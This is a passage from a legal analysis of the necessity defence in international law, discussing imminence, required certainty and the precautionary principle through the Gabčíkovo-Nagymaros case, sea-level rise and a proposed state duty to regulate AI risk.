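Some simplified cases help to separate the three meanings. The answers below concern imminence alone.

| Case | Near in time? | Inevitable unless someone acts? | Last chance to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid is certain to strike in thirty years | No | Yes | Not yet, if a later mission would still work |
| A coin toss tomorrow decides whether a disaster follows | Yes | No, the chance is one in two | Yes, if nobody can intervene after the toss |
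| Pollution is slowly poisoning an aquifer | The first traces are, but the serious harm may not be | Yes, if the evidence shows that it will spoil the water | Only when the damage is about to become irreversible |
| A harm is decades away, but a state can stop it only this month | No | Only if the evidence shows that it will occur | Yes |

The asteroid is the best argument for the Court's exception. It would be absurd to treat a certain catastrophe as legally irrelevant because it is thirty years away. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on earth*, an advisory group on planetary defence created under the United Nations has noted that necessity might excuse the use of a prohibited nuclear weapon to deflect an asteroid, though applying the rule would be very complicated. The paper *Reacting to Near-Earth Object Impact* suggests that states may be justified in acting before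 an impact is certain, if it is "more than likely".

Calling the asteroid imminent would not entitle a state to launch a nuclear weapon immediately. With thirty years left before impact, governments could probably try other methods or ask each other for consent. The plea would become stronger as those options failed, even if the estimated date of impact never changed. Manton's account is strongest on this part of the problem.

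The coin toss shows that nearness is a poor guide to likelihood, since the decisive event is a day away but the disaster is exactly as likely as not. The peril is imminent if only time matters, but not if imminence requires inevitability. It meets the timing requirement of the last-chance test, but a one-in-two chance falls short of the very high expectation that Schmitt described. The ILC's exclusion of "contingent" perils might also count against the state, because the toss could still go the other way. Most governments would still want to act, which suggests that the existing definitions do not deal well with large risks that are immediate but far from certain.

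Hungary's fears for the Szigetköz resembled the aquifer case. Whether harm to an aquifer is near depends on what counts as the harm, since traces of pollution may reach the groundwater years before anyone has to stop drinking it. Inevitability is a better test if hydrologists can show that the pollutant will spoil the supply unless someone intervenes. The last chance to intervene might pass while the water still tastes clean.

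In the final case, a state that had to wait until the harm was near would lose its only remedy. If it could prove that the harm was certain, it could already rely on the Court's exception, and the one-month deadline would help it show that a breach was the only way to prevent the harm. The last-chance test affects whether a harm counts as imminent when the evidence is strong but falls short of certainty. Arimatsu and Schmitt ask for reliable intelligence and reasonable grounds, which a government is much more likely to have than proof that a harm decades away is inevitable.

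### When proof comes too late

A state may not be able to prove a danger until it is too late to prevent it. If the evidence becomes sufficient while action would still work, the state can wait for proof and then act. Otherwise, it must choose between acting early without a legal excuse and waiting until it has an excuse but can no longer prevent the danger.

Hungary may have been in this position, because its scientists wanted to monitor the finished works first. The problem is worst for harms that become irreversible before they show. Schaller reports that Foster would address it by interpreting imminence more generously when the doubt is scientific than when it concerns what someone will decide to do. She reasons that a peril may objectively exist before science has found evidence of it.

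The last-chance test solves only part of this problem. It lets a state with good evidence of a distant harm act before the harm comes close, but it does not help a state that lacks such evidence. An engineer who will lose access to a dam tomorrow has a reason to hurry her inspection, but no more reason than before to believe that the wall is failing. To excuse a state whose last chance to act comes before good evidence is available, a court would have to accept weaker evidence, however it interpreted "imminent".

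Denying the excuse does not physically stop a state from acting. A government convinced that a disaster was coming could breach its obligation and pay reparation, and if the disaster were large enough, the reparation would be small compared with the harm avoided. But a state without an excuse must also end any continuing breach. If the danger lay in performing the treaty, as Hungary believed, the law would then require the state to perform it anyway.

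The main argument against the last-chance test is that governments would use it too early. Schaller considers it "particularly prone to abuse", because a state could fairly easily claim that it had to act now or lose its chance. Other governments would find the claim hard to check, because whether a state is about to lose its chance often depends on its own intelligence and technical abilities, which it will want to keep secret. If its action succeeds, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A government might also create its own last chance by putting off easier remedies, although the rule against contributing to the situation should exclude the worst cases.

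Cyber operations are especially easy to misjudge. Schaller gives the example of foreign code discovered in a computer system, which might be there for spying or as the first step in a devastating attack. If a state could treat every such discovery as its last chance to respond, it might breach international law in order to prevent an attack that nobody had planned, and the other side might retaliate.

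The other conditions of necessity provide some protection. Schaller notes that the more distant a harm is, the harder it may be to show that it is probable and severe enough, and that only early action can prevent it. But judges usually apply these conditions after the state has acted. The Court ruled on Hungary's conduct eight years later, and many disputes never reach a court.

Schaller would therefore add duties that apply during the emergency. His model is the 1969 convention on oil pollution, which governments adopted soon after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. It requires a state that intervenes against a stricken ship on the high seas to evaluate whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, consult the others affected and notify them of what it does. It also provides for compensation and the settlement of disputes. He suggests governments could begin with a non-binding code of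 conduct for cyber emergencies.

Such duties would help less in Lahmann's pipeline case, where the operators have only hours. But a government with a month to act has time to show its evidence to the states concerned and ask for their consent. If it did neither before breaking its obligation, a court would have good reason to doubt that the breach was the only way to avert the peril.

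## Certainty: how likely the harm must be

The International Court of Justice's exception for distant perils depends on how sure a state must be that the harm will come. Neither the Court nor the ILC has given a percentage. They have instead described the required certainty in different phrases, and a plea that satisfies one could fail under another.

### Four standards, from strictest to loosest

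In paragraph 54 of its 1997 judgment, the Court said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was "certain and inevitable". In paragraph 56 it considered whether the danger to the Szigetköz was "sufficiently certain". The International Law Commission used milder wording in its 2001 commentary, which requires the evidence reasonably available at the time to "clearly" establish the peril.

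The mildest version of the article on necessity would have covered a peril "the occurrence of which could not reasonably be excluded on the best information available". Crawford (1999) recorded it as a possibility in a footnote to *Second report on State responsibility* but did not recommend it, and it never became law.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What a state would have to show |
|---|---|---|
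| "Certain and inevitable" | The Court, on distant perils in general | The harm will occur unless someone prevents it |
| "Sufficiently certain" | The Court, on the Szigetköz | The harm is certain enough, by a measure the Court did not state |
| "Clearly established" | The ILC's 2001 commentary | Good evidence of a threat, even if some doubt about the future remains |
| "Could not reasonably be excluded" | The wording Crawford recorded but did not adopt | Nobody with the best information could reasonably rule the harm out |

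The order is only approximate, because the phrases describe different things. "Certain and inevitable" describes how likely the harm is. "Clearly established" describes how good the evidence must be, and the evidence must establish a peril, which is a kind of risk. If excellent records show that one in five tremors of a certain type leads to an eruption, volcanologists could clearly establish a risk after such a tremor, even though the volcano would probably not erupt. Conversely, a single unconfirmed intelligence report might describe an attack as fixed for Friday. The harm is close to certain if the report is true, but the evidence is poor.

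The Court itself switched between the two measures. It called the danger to the Szigetköz insufficiently certain, and in the next paragraph concluded that Hungary's perils at both sites were "not sufficiently established". The difference didn't matter for Hungary, which could show neither a high probability nor good evidence, but it would matter a great deal to a state with strong evidence of a moderate risk.

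Hungary would have had a much better case under the wording in Crawford's footnote, because scientists who cannot evaluate a project's effects can hardly rule them out. It would still have lost on the other conditions.

A stricter standard is not necessarily more authoritative. The judgment formally binds only Hungary and Slovakia, though other courts give great weight to what the Court says about customary law. The ILC's commentary binds nobody, but tribunals often rely on it. Crawford's footnote has no legal force, and a state that based its plea on it would be relying on words that the ILC could have adopted but did not.

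### Whether less than certainty could be enough

The Court's sentence on distant perils is more permissive than its critics sometimes suggest. A long-term peril "might be held" to be imminent "as soon as" the state establishes that it is certain and inevitable. Read literally, this makes certainty sufficient, or possibly sufficient, but not necessary. Passengers told that they may board as soon as they have shown a passport will probably assume that they need one, but the airline has not ruled out an identity card.

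The context supports the permissive reading. The Court had just equated imminence with immediacy, and it began the sentence with "That does not exclude". It was explaining that its definition could still cover some distant perils, and it had no reason at that point to set a minimum probability.

The Court's grammar also allows a looser reading, though a strained one. The Court wrote that the harm, however far off, must not be "thereby any less certain and inevitable". Read literally, this means only that distance must not make the harm less certain. A distant harm would then have to be just as certain as a near one, and for near perils the Court said only that imminence goes far beyond possibility. This reading is strained because it gives the words "certain and inevitable" almost no effect.

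The Court's application of its own sentence suggests a stricter rule. In the Szigetköz it looked for a danger that was "sufficiently certain". It never asked whether the harm was probable, as one would expect if probable harm could have been enough.

That silence is not conclusive. Hungary's scientists had not shown that the harm was even probable, so the Court could reject the plea without deciding how likely a harm must be. Even so, the most natural reading of the two paragraphs together is that a distant harm must be very nearly certain. Because of the word "sufficiently", a later court could accept a somewhat lower probability without contradicting the judgment, but it would have to explain why.

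### Inevitable unless the state acts

Harm is "inevitable" if it will happen unless someone acts. The certainty standard therefore requires the chance of harm to be close to 100 per cent if the state keeps its obligation. Breaking the obligation must also reduce that chance substantially.

Suppose a breach would cut the risk of a disaster from 98 per cent to 5 per cent. The disaster is practically inevitable unless the state acts, so the state can meet a strict certainty standard. If the breach would cut the risk only from 98 per cent to 97 per cent, the danger is just as certain, but the breach is nearly useless. If it would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, it would remove almost all of the danger, and many governments would consider it prudent. The plea would still fail under the strict standard, because the disaster was unlikely even without the breach.

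To estimate what will happen if a state complies, one also has to predict what everyone else will do. It is reasonable to ask what others would probably have done, judging from the evidence at the time. The Court reasoned in roughly this way when it noted that negotiations under way in 1989 might have led to a review of the project. A state allowed to assume that nobody else would act could make almost any danger look inevitable, but hardly any man-made danger would qualify if the state had to assume that every other government and company would behave responsibly.

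The state's own lawful options raise a similar difficulty. In Hungary's case, the Court considered the option of putting gravel into the river under the "only means" condition, though one could also say that this option meant the loss of Budapest's wells was not inevitable. The Court's approach is tidier because otherwise the same fact would defeat the plea twice, and a judge might mistake a well-proven danger with a cheap remedy for an unproven one.

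### Crawford's objection and the wording he left out

Crawford reviewed the draft article on necessity two years after the judgment. In a passage that Manton quotes, he objected that a peril has by definition not yet occurred, so a state cannot have to prove that it would certainly have occurred if the state had not acted. He presented this part of the report to the International Law Commission on 15 June 1999. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he gave the examples of a state acting to conserve a species and a state destroying a large structure, such as a dam, that seemed in danger of collapse. He argued that nobody could make an infallible prediction before the catastrophe, so the article should not require proof "beyond the shadow of a doubt".

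The objection has force because the more effectively a government prevents a harm, the less evidence there will be that it needed to act. If it drains a reservoir and demolishes a cracked dam, for example, nobody will ever see whether the dam would have burst.

If "certain" means free of serious doubt, the Court's standard is demanding but not incoherent, so Manton's view that Crawford exposed a logical flaw in the judgment seems too strong. Courts often decide what would have happened in different circumstances without perfect knowledge, for instance when they calculate the profits a business lost through a breach of contract. A state pleading necessity only needs a good forecast, and some forecasts are practically certain, such as that a store of explosives will blow up when a burning fuse is about to reach it.

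The remaining objection is that a strict standard unfairly gives more protection against dangers that are easy to calculate, whether or not those dangers are worse. Scientists can sometimes predict an orbit or a burning fuse with practical certainty, but they can rarely do so for a fishery, and economists can rarely do so for a banking system.

Crawford agreed partly with the Court and partly with Hungary. Although he had represented Hungary, he told the International Law Commission that the Court was right that uncertainty alone could not trigger necessity. He also admitted to "some vacillation" before deciding to leave the precautionary principle out of the article. That principle limits the use of scientific doubt as a reason for delay, and the wording in his footnote would have moved the article towards it.

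He was partly concerned about the law's stability. In the report, as Manton quotes it, he found the arguments on each side "rather evenly balanced". But he wanted to keep the defence narrow and thought the commentary could deal with scientific uncertainty. At the meeting he added that the Court had already endorsed the draft article, and that necessity was at the "outer edge" of international law's tolerance for wrongful conduct. He still invited the drafting committee to consider making the article somewhat more sensitive to scientific uncertainty. In the end the ILC left the issue to the commentary, and Article 25 does not mention it.

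This makes it difficult to argue that Article 25 already means what the looser wording says, though it does not show that the looser wording was wrong in principle.

At the same meeting Crawford proposed a more lenient standard for distress, the defence for officials who act to save lives. He thought a reasonable belief that lives were at risk should be enough, even if it turned out to be wrong. A pilot who sees a warning light with passengers aboard has no time to investigate fully. Governments pleading necessity usually have more time and more scientists to consult, which justifies holding them to a stricter standard. That justification is weaker when a government has only hours to act, as in Lahmann's example of the gas pipeline.

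### Manton's likelihood test

Manton would ask whether the peril was sufficiently likely. The state would need a scientific basis for its claim but would not have to show that the harm was certain or inevitable. Where the science is uncertain, he would let the precautionary principle lower the required probability, though he does not say by how much.

The test would make a difference where a state has positive evidence of a probable harm. Suppose marine biologists estimate a 75 per cent chance that a fish stock will collapse within fifteen years if foreign fleets keep their treaty access, and the coastal state closes its waters. On the strict reading of the Court's sentence, the collapse is too distant and too doubtful to count as a grave and imminent peril. Under Manton's test, the state would probably have established its peril, and the next question would be whether it could have protected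 the fish without breaking the treaty.

Manton concedes that his test would not have helped Hungary, which offered too little positive evidence of harm. His test is therefore much stricter than the wording in Crawford's footnote, which Hungary might well have satisfied. Apart from the word "clearly", Manton's test is close to the ILC's commentary.

The proposal's weakness is that "likely" is vague. It usually means more likely than not, but people also call a one-in-three chance of rain likely enough to take an umbrella. Courts cope with other standards that have no number, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a government pleading necessity has a harder task than a jury, because it must apply the standard to itself before it acts and will learn years later whether a court agrees.

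### Strictness as a guard against abuse

The Court held that states may rely on necessity only on an exceptional basis, quoting the ILC's 1980 explanation that the plea is "even more rarely admissible" than the other defences. Requiring a high likelihood of harm helps keep the plea rare. The government that wants to escape the treaty is also the first to estimate the danger, and it can raise its estimate by changing a few assumptions in a model. A doubtful harm is harder to present as certain, because a single credible contrary forecast counts against the claim.

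The wording that Crawford left out is the most open to abuse. No engineer can completely exclude a disaster at a large dam, a nuclear reactor or a gas pipeline. The word "reasonably" would screen out some far-fetched claims, but a partner that no longer wanted to pay for such a project could often point to a serious accident that nobody could reasonably rule out. The other partner, which had spent its money and done nothing wrong, would have to rely on the remaining conditions.

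Manton thinks fears of abuse are unfounded. He describes necessity as a safety valve that gives international law enough flexibility to survive. Crawford made a related point to the International Law Commission about the rule that a state may sometimes end a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. He said lawyers had once predicted that this rule would cause massive instability, but it had not, because courts treated such claims with extreme caution and usually rejected them.

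The arbitrations that followed Argentina's economic crisis suggest that the other conditions can be very strict on their own. The tribunal in *CMS v Argentina* (2005) accepted that the crisis was severe but rejected the plea, partly because economists disagreed about whether Argentina could have chosen different policies. Tribunals in two later cases, brought by Enron and Sempra, reasoned similarly. Manton criticises all three tribunals for not examining whether the alternatives were feasible and would have worked. A lower standard of likelihood would not have helped a state that lost because it might have had other options.

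The argument from abuse is convincing against a test of mere possibility, but much less so against a test that requires good evidence of probable harm, because a state with such evidence is not inventing an excuse. A test can also be too strict. The Court linked necessity to the Latin maxim *summum jus summa injuria*, meaning that the law applied to its limit can produce the greatest injustice. The defence would not prevent that injustice if no state could ever prove enough to use it.

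### Sea-level rise

Sea-level rise is a good test of these standards because part of the danger is as certain as a forecast about nature can be, while other parts are very uncertain. Legal scholars have named global warming among the crises that might lead states to plead necessity.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its likelihood terms as numerical probabilities. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 per cent, and "likely" means at least 66 per cent. In its 2021 assessment of the physical science, the panel considered it virtually certain that the average sea level would keep rising throughout this century. Past warming will itself cause further rise, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and ice sheets respond slowly.

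The size and timing of the rise are less clear. Depending on emissions, the panel's likely ranges run from about 15 to 29 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average by 2050, and from 28 centimetres to just over a metre by 2100. The panel could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. Over the next 2,000 years, it expected a rise of two to three metres even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, though with low confidence.

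A state could match each of these findings to a different legal standard. Further sea-level rise is certain enough to meet the strictest standard. A rise of 28 centimetres or more by 2100 could reasonably be argued to meet Manton's likelihood test. The two-metre rise would satisfy only the wording in Crawford's footnote, which the panel's phrase closely resembles.

The state must keep to one of these descriptions and show that the peril it describes meets every condition. For example, it cannot prove that the sea is certain to rise and then rely on the damage that a two-metre rise would cause. The certain rise might be only a few centimetres, which may not be grave, and the two-metre rise is not certain.

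Suppose a state closes a foreign-owned coal mine in breach of an investment treaty and says it is protecting its coast from sea-level rise. Closing the mine cannot prevent the rise that past warming has already made certain. It might slightly reduce the additional rise, but that rise is uncertain because it depends on what every other country burns over the coming decades. If the state has been a large emitter, the rule against contributing to the situation could also count against it.

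A low-lying island state that wanted to adapt to the rise would have a stronger case. It might, for example, have promised a neighbour not to dredge a reef they share, but then take sand from the reef to raise its main island. It says the peril is the loss of its drinking water, and its hydrologists have shown that the wells will turn salty once the local sea level is half a metre higher, unless the land is raised. The sea might reach that level this century if emissions are high, but perhaps not until well into the next if they are very low. The date is uncertain by many decades, but the Court's exception covers harm that is certain, "however far off it might be".

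The interest at stake would easily qualify as essential. Manton notes that Roberto Ago, who guided the ILC's work on the 1980 draft, gave the survival of part of a state's population as an example of an essential interest. An inland state acting on the islanders' behalf would have a weaker plea. Crawford later acknowledged that allowing pleas based on the international community's interests was a "progressive development" of the law, and Manton finds little practice to support it.

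The island state would still need local evidence, because sea level does not rise evenly around the world, waves can build up some coral islands by depositing sand, and drought or heavy pumping can also spoil a well. If its scientists could account for these factors, the state would probably have less trouble showing certainty than explaining why it could not buy sand elsewhere or desalinate its water in the decades before the wells failed.

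## Precaution: whether scientific doubt lowers the burden

A state that cannot show that a harm is nearly certain may argue that the precautionary principle relieves it of having to. The principle took shape in environmental law in the late 1980s and early 1990s and deals with threats that scientists have noticed but cannot yet confirm or measure. If it applied to necessity, a state might be able to prove a peril with weaker evidence than the International Court of Justice required of Hungary.

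Nagy compares precaution to insurance. A state spends a modest amount or gives something up now to protect itself against an enormous or irreversible loss that may never come. Prevention, by contrast, deals with already foreseeable harm, as when a town fences off a known sinkhole. The town would be taking a precaution if it stopped building because surveyors had found cracks they could not explain.

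### The text of Principle 15

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in June 1992. It requires states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying cost-effective measures that would protect the environment.

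A government may still reject such a measure for other reasons, such as a cost out of proportion to the benefit. The principle applies only where there is a threat, not to every imaginable harm. Its text does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, which is what Hungary most needed to know.

It leaves much else open. Manton cites a leading textbook's doubt that Principle 15 could work as a rule of law, since it does not specify what measures a state should take. Nagy, drawing on a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, adds that nobody had settled whether the principle applied outside environmental law, whether it required a state to stop an activity or only to study it, or whether it shifted the burden of proof. Lawyers also disagree on the name. American officials prefer "approach" and European Union institutions prefer "principle", though Nicolas de Sadeleer,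 a specialist whom Nagy quotes, dismisses the difference as a squabble over words.

The precautionary principle was still forming when Hungary stopped work in 1989, three years before the Rio conference. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had mentioned "precautionary measures" in its preamble, but a group of environment ministers endorsed the general principle only in May 1990. To judge Hungary's conduct by the principle, the Court would also have had to explain why it applied to decisions made in 1989.

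### Hungary's pleadings and the Court's silence

Hungary relied on precaution in its first written submission, less than two years after Rio. Nagy reports that Hungary used the principle mainly to complain that Czechoslovakia had not investigated the project's environmental effects. Hungary argued that a state whose activities are likely to damage a neighbour's environment must show that they will not, and must change or abandon its plans if it cannot. This would have moved the burden of proof to the other side. When it defended its decision to stop work, Hungary discussed scientific uncertainty at length but rested its case on necessity. It later connected the two, citing the growing evidence of a real risk of irreversible harm as one reason for invoking necessity.

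Slovakia at first denied that precaution was a rule of general international law. It also argued that Hungary had not shown any serious or irreversible threat, and mocked the idea that the "mere incantation" of likely harm could oblige Slovakia to prove the opposite. At the 1997 hearings, its counsel conceded that a credible threat of serious or irreversible damage calls for cost-effective measures even without full certainty, but denied that the evidence showed such a threat. Hungary replied that the most cost-effective measures in 1989 were to do more studies and avoid irreversible steps such as damming the river at Dunakiliti.

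By then the two sides broadly agreed about what precaution meant but disagreed about its relationship to the treaty. Hungary thought the newer principle should prevail, while Slovakia thought it could only help to interpret the treaty. Crawford, in a later essay that Nagy quotes, was surprised that the Court sidestepped a principle whose content both parties accepted.

Nagy argues that the Court wanted to avoid two difficult tasks, deciding the legal status of precaution and then weighing the scientific evidence to see how great the risk and the uncertainty were. He describes a choice between strengthening new environmental norms and relying on safer, older ones, and concludes that in 1997 it was too early to strengthen the new ones.

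This is a plausible inference about the judges' motives, but the judgment does not explain the omission. Nagy also wonders how the Court could reject the danger from the Nagymaros reservoir without deciding whose science was better. This is less puzzling than he suggests, because a court can find that a party has not proved its case without preferring the other side's experts.

Nagy reads the Court's sentence about distant perils as leaving more room for precaution. Since a peril is a risk, he argues, only the risk of damage has to be certain, not the damage itself. But the Court wrote that the "realization" of the peril must be certain and inevitable, which more naturally refers to the harm occurring. Nagy accepts that the Court left precaution out of its account of necessity.

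He believes that a court might decide the dispute differently today. Precaution could have helped Hungary prove a peril, but it would not have overcome the Court's findings on alternatives and on Hungary's own contribution to the situation, so the plea of necessity would probably still have failed.

### Arguments for reading precaution into necessity

Manton cites articles by Daniel Dobos (2002), Caroline Foster (2008) and Malgosia Fitzmaurice (2010) that criticize the Court for ignoring the realities of scientific evidence. Forecasts of environmental harm always involve some doubt, so a test that demands certainty will exclude almost all of them. Manton thinks the criticism is partly justified.

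This is a good argument against requiring certainty, but a court could accept it without mentioning precaution. The ILC's commentary already allows for some uncertainty. The problem also arises outside environmental cases. Manton acknowledges that economic crises are hard to predict too, but a government pleading necessity over its debts cannot rely on Principle 15.

Foster goes further, proposing to treat scientific doubt more generously than doubt about human decisions. A peril may exist before anyone has found evidence of it, but a state facing an undiscovered peril has the same evidence as a state facing none, so a rule that excused the first would also have to excuse the second. Both states would have good reason to investigate, and perhaps to pause their own risky projects, but that is a weak basis for making a treaty partner bear the loss.

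In his own argument, Manton borrows an idea that Vaughan Lowe, another international lawyer, developed for sustainable development. Lowe observed that states do not break international law every time they do something unsustainable, such as pumping oil, and concluded that sustainable development is not a rule that directly binds them. Judges can still use it to adjust the boundaries between established rules that overlap or conflict. Lowe called this a "meta-principle". Manton suggests that precaution works the same way, and this is his basis for lowering the required likelihood where the science is uncertain.

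Treating precaution as a principle that only influences other rules avoids the long dispute over whether it is itself a binding rule. The main weakness of this approach is that it does not determine how far those other rules should move. The court should also consider the principle that states must keep their treaties, which favours a strict test. The ILC could have settled the matter, but it left both precaution and the wording in Crawford's footnote out of Article 25.

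Manton's version avoids much of this objection because a state would still need a scientific basis for its fear. But with that limit, precaution adds little to the ILC's commentary beyond a reason to read "clearly" less strictly.

### Rulings since 1997

The Court returned to precaution in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, in which Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had allowed on a river the two countries share. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" in interpreting and applying their treaty on the river, but said that this does not reverse the burden of proof. It found that Uruguay had broken some procedural obligations, but found too little evidence that it had broken its substantive ones. The Court's statement about the burden of proof concerned whether a state had complied with a treaty, not whether necessity excused a breach. It still weakens the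 argument about that burden that Hungary had made in the 1990s. A state pleading necessity has even less reason to expect its opponent to carry the burden.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more receptive to precaution. In 1999 it told Australia, New Zealand and Japan to act with "prudence and caution" to protect a tuna stock. In 2011 its seabed chamber advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies, and treated precaution as part of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm by those under its control. The duty applies even where scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

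The tribunal extended this reasoning to climate change in an advisory opinion of May 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on the duty to regulate AI, quotes the tribunal's view that "scientific certainty is not required" when states determine the measures necessary to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases. When certainty is lacking, states must apply the precautionary approach as part of their due diligence. "Necessary" here describes the measures a state must take to fulfil its duty to protect the sea, whereas a plea of necessity is an excuse for failing to fulfil a duty.

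In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the Court agreed that precaution is an integral part of due diligence under the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. It adopted the seabed chamber's view that a state fails in this duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. It also held that the required care increases with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm.

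This was a change for the Court. Nagy wrote in 2022 that it had never referred to precaution as part of its own findings. But the 2025 passage explains what the duty to prevent harm requires, and does not lower the proof needed to excuse the breach of another obligation. The opinion also did not depend on the sort of ignorance that Hungary faced. Foster notes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* that the Court relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the best available science.

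A state pleading necessity could still cite these rulings as evidence that courts now take uncertain threats more seriously, but not as authority for its plea.

### From restraint to breach

Most precautionary measures restrict an activity under a state's own control. Suppose inspectors suspect that a factory's solvent is entering the groundwater, but their tests are inconclusive. The government can suspend the factory's licence while they investigate. If the solvent turns out to be harmless, the country has lost some production, and its own government must answer for the decision.

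Suppose the government has promised a neighbouring state a fixed supply of the factory's product. If it stops deliveries and the solvent turns out to be harmless, the neighbour will have suffered for nothing. The evidence is the same as before, but the neighbour did not choose the precaution and may have no say in ending it. Evidence good enough for the first decision may therefore be too weak to excuse breaking the promise.

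Fitzmaurice, in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case and Water Law*, summarises an analysis by Leslie-Anne Duvic-Paoli that supports this distinction. Duvic-Paoli argues that the 1997 judgment failed to separate the threshold at which a state must take care to prevent environmental harm from the higher threshold at which a peril is grave and imminent enough for necessity. Hungary's evidence could have met the first threshold but not the second, in which case the danger might have called for preventive measures without entitling Hungary to abandon the works.

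Precaution and necessity also differ in who decides. In a 2000 policy statement that Nagy quotes, the European Commission described judging an "acceptable" level of risk as an eminently political responsibility. That makes sense when a government regulates for the people it answers to. But a government pleading necessity asks other states to accept the consequences of its judgment, so that judgment cannot be final.

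Hungary wanted to restrain its own construction work, which the treaty required, so precaution in the ordinary sense was also a breach. This is the best argument for extending the precautionary principle to necessity, because a state would otherwise have to help create a danger that it had good reason to fear.

A court can often consider precaution without excusing a breach. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary and Slovakia had to apply current environmental standards when carrying out the 1977 treaty's commitments on water quality and nature. It told them to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant and to agree on how much water to release into the old riverbed. Precaution could thus change how the parties performed the treaty while it stayed in force. A state whose treaty has no such commitments has less room to adapt its performance this way, and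 would have to seek its partner's consent.

Some treaties also contain exceptions for health or safety. World Trade Organization rules, for example, let a government take provisional health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the organisation's Appellate Body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A state that stays within such an exception has not broken the treaty, so it does not need to plead necessity. But in a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body held that precaution does not by itself displace the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. Druzin and colleagues also concede that precaution does not relieve states of their trade and investment obligations.

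A supporter of precautionary necessity could make a serious argument that compensation would remove the unfairness, since the state could act early and pay for its partner's losses. But Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed, and some losses are hard to repair with money. At most, precaution supports the view that a court should not reject good evidence of a threat because some doubt remains, which does not show that another state should bear the losses when the evidence is thin.

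### When the breach is also risky

The argument is even harder to make when breaking the obligation might itself cause serious harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, warns that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing", because it can forbid both regulation and inaction. Banning a pesticide, for example, may protect rivers but also reduce harvests. Anyone who takes the risk to rivers seriously despite uncertainty should treat the risk to harvests the same way.

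Suppose a government fears that warming will soon dry up the rivers that water its farms. It sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, although a treaty prohibits this. Precaution counts in favor of the breach because the rivers might have failed without it, though the government's scientists cannot be sure of that. It also counts against the breach, because nobody can be sure that the spraying won't disrupt rainfall elsewhere.

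Article 25 protects the essential interests of those whom the breach would affect. If a court accepted weaker evidence of the peril because the science was uncertain, it should therefore also accept weaker evidence that the breach would harm others. Otherwise, precaution would benefit only the state that breached its obligation. Relaxing the standard for both might leave that state no better off, because it could then have more difficulty showing that its response was safe enough.

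Hungary's withdrawal carried a risk of this kind, because Czechoslovakia responded with Variant C, which damaged the wetland Hungary had wanted to protect. Nobody could have measured that risk in 1989, but a careful assessment of the decision to stop would have had to consider what a partner with a largely finished power station might do next.

Sunstein does support precaution where a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability. There he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means. This approach can decide between two options when one risks catastrophe and the other only a tolerable loss. It offers little help in the spraying example, where both warming and the attempt to stop it might be disastrous.

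### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues apply precaution to the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because of this risk, but they do not argue for a plea of necessity.

"Grave and Imminent Peril" argues that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that it applies beyond the environment, citing agreements on food safety, chemicals and biotechnology. The paper adds that the principle was always partly about protecting people, since the declarations from which it grew put human life and health at their centre. It argues that the warnings of many AI researchers are enough to show a threat of serious or irreversible damage, although it acknowledges that scientists disagree about how probable the threat is, and even about whether it exists. It compares this situation to that of small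 island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, whose representative said of waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Druzin and colleagues prefer to read precaution as requiring governments to regulate, rather than merely justifying those that choose to, and they cite the seabed chamber's opinion in support.

Human rights law supplies the rest of the argument. The right to life forbids states to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats that others create. This second duty matters because private companies develop much of AI but have no direct obligations under international human rights law. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 2019 that the duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no one dies. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered danger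 from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The article derives from such decisions a duty to assess the risks of AI and to create a system of laws and supervision, which might include licensing. It does not specify the exact form of regulation.

Each step is open to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and one scholar cited in the article would confine it to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in discussing environmental degradation and climate change, so extending it to AI requires an analogy that states may reject. The European Court of Human Rights has also used a narrower test in some cases, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues answer that this test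 is better suited to police protection than to dangers to society as a whole. They can point to European decisions on hazardous sites that required states to act before any harm occurred.

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are substantial and certain while the existential danger is disputed. Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 requires measures to be cost-effective but does not require their benefits to outweigh their costs. That answers an objection to the principle's wording, but only part of McGinnis's worry. If AI could cure diseases, slowing it down might also lead to deaths, and the right to life would then be a reason both for and against slowing it. The reply is stronger against doing nothing than against choosing light regulation over a ban.

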